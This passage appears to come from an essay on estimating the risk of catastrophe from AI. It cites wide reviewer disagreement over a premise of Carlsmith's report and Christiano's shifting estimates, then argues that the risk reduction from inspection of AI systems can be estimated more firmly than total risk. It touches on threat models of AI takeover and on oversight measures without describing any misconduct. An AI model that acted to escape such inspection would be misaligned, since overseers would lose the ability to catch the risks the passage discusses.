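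Most importantly, the inputs are guesses. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, David Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 75 per cent. Christiano says that he might put the chance of a really bad outcome at 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Both differences are much larger than a fall from 46 to 42 per cent.

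But we can sometimes estimate the difference between two totals better than either total. You may not know whether a journey will take three hours or six, and still be fairly sure that closing one road will add about twenty minutes. Similarly, Christiano could change his mind every day about the total risk and still believe that inspection, with a middling response, would remove about a tenth of it.
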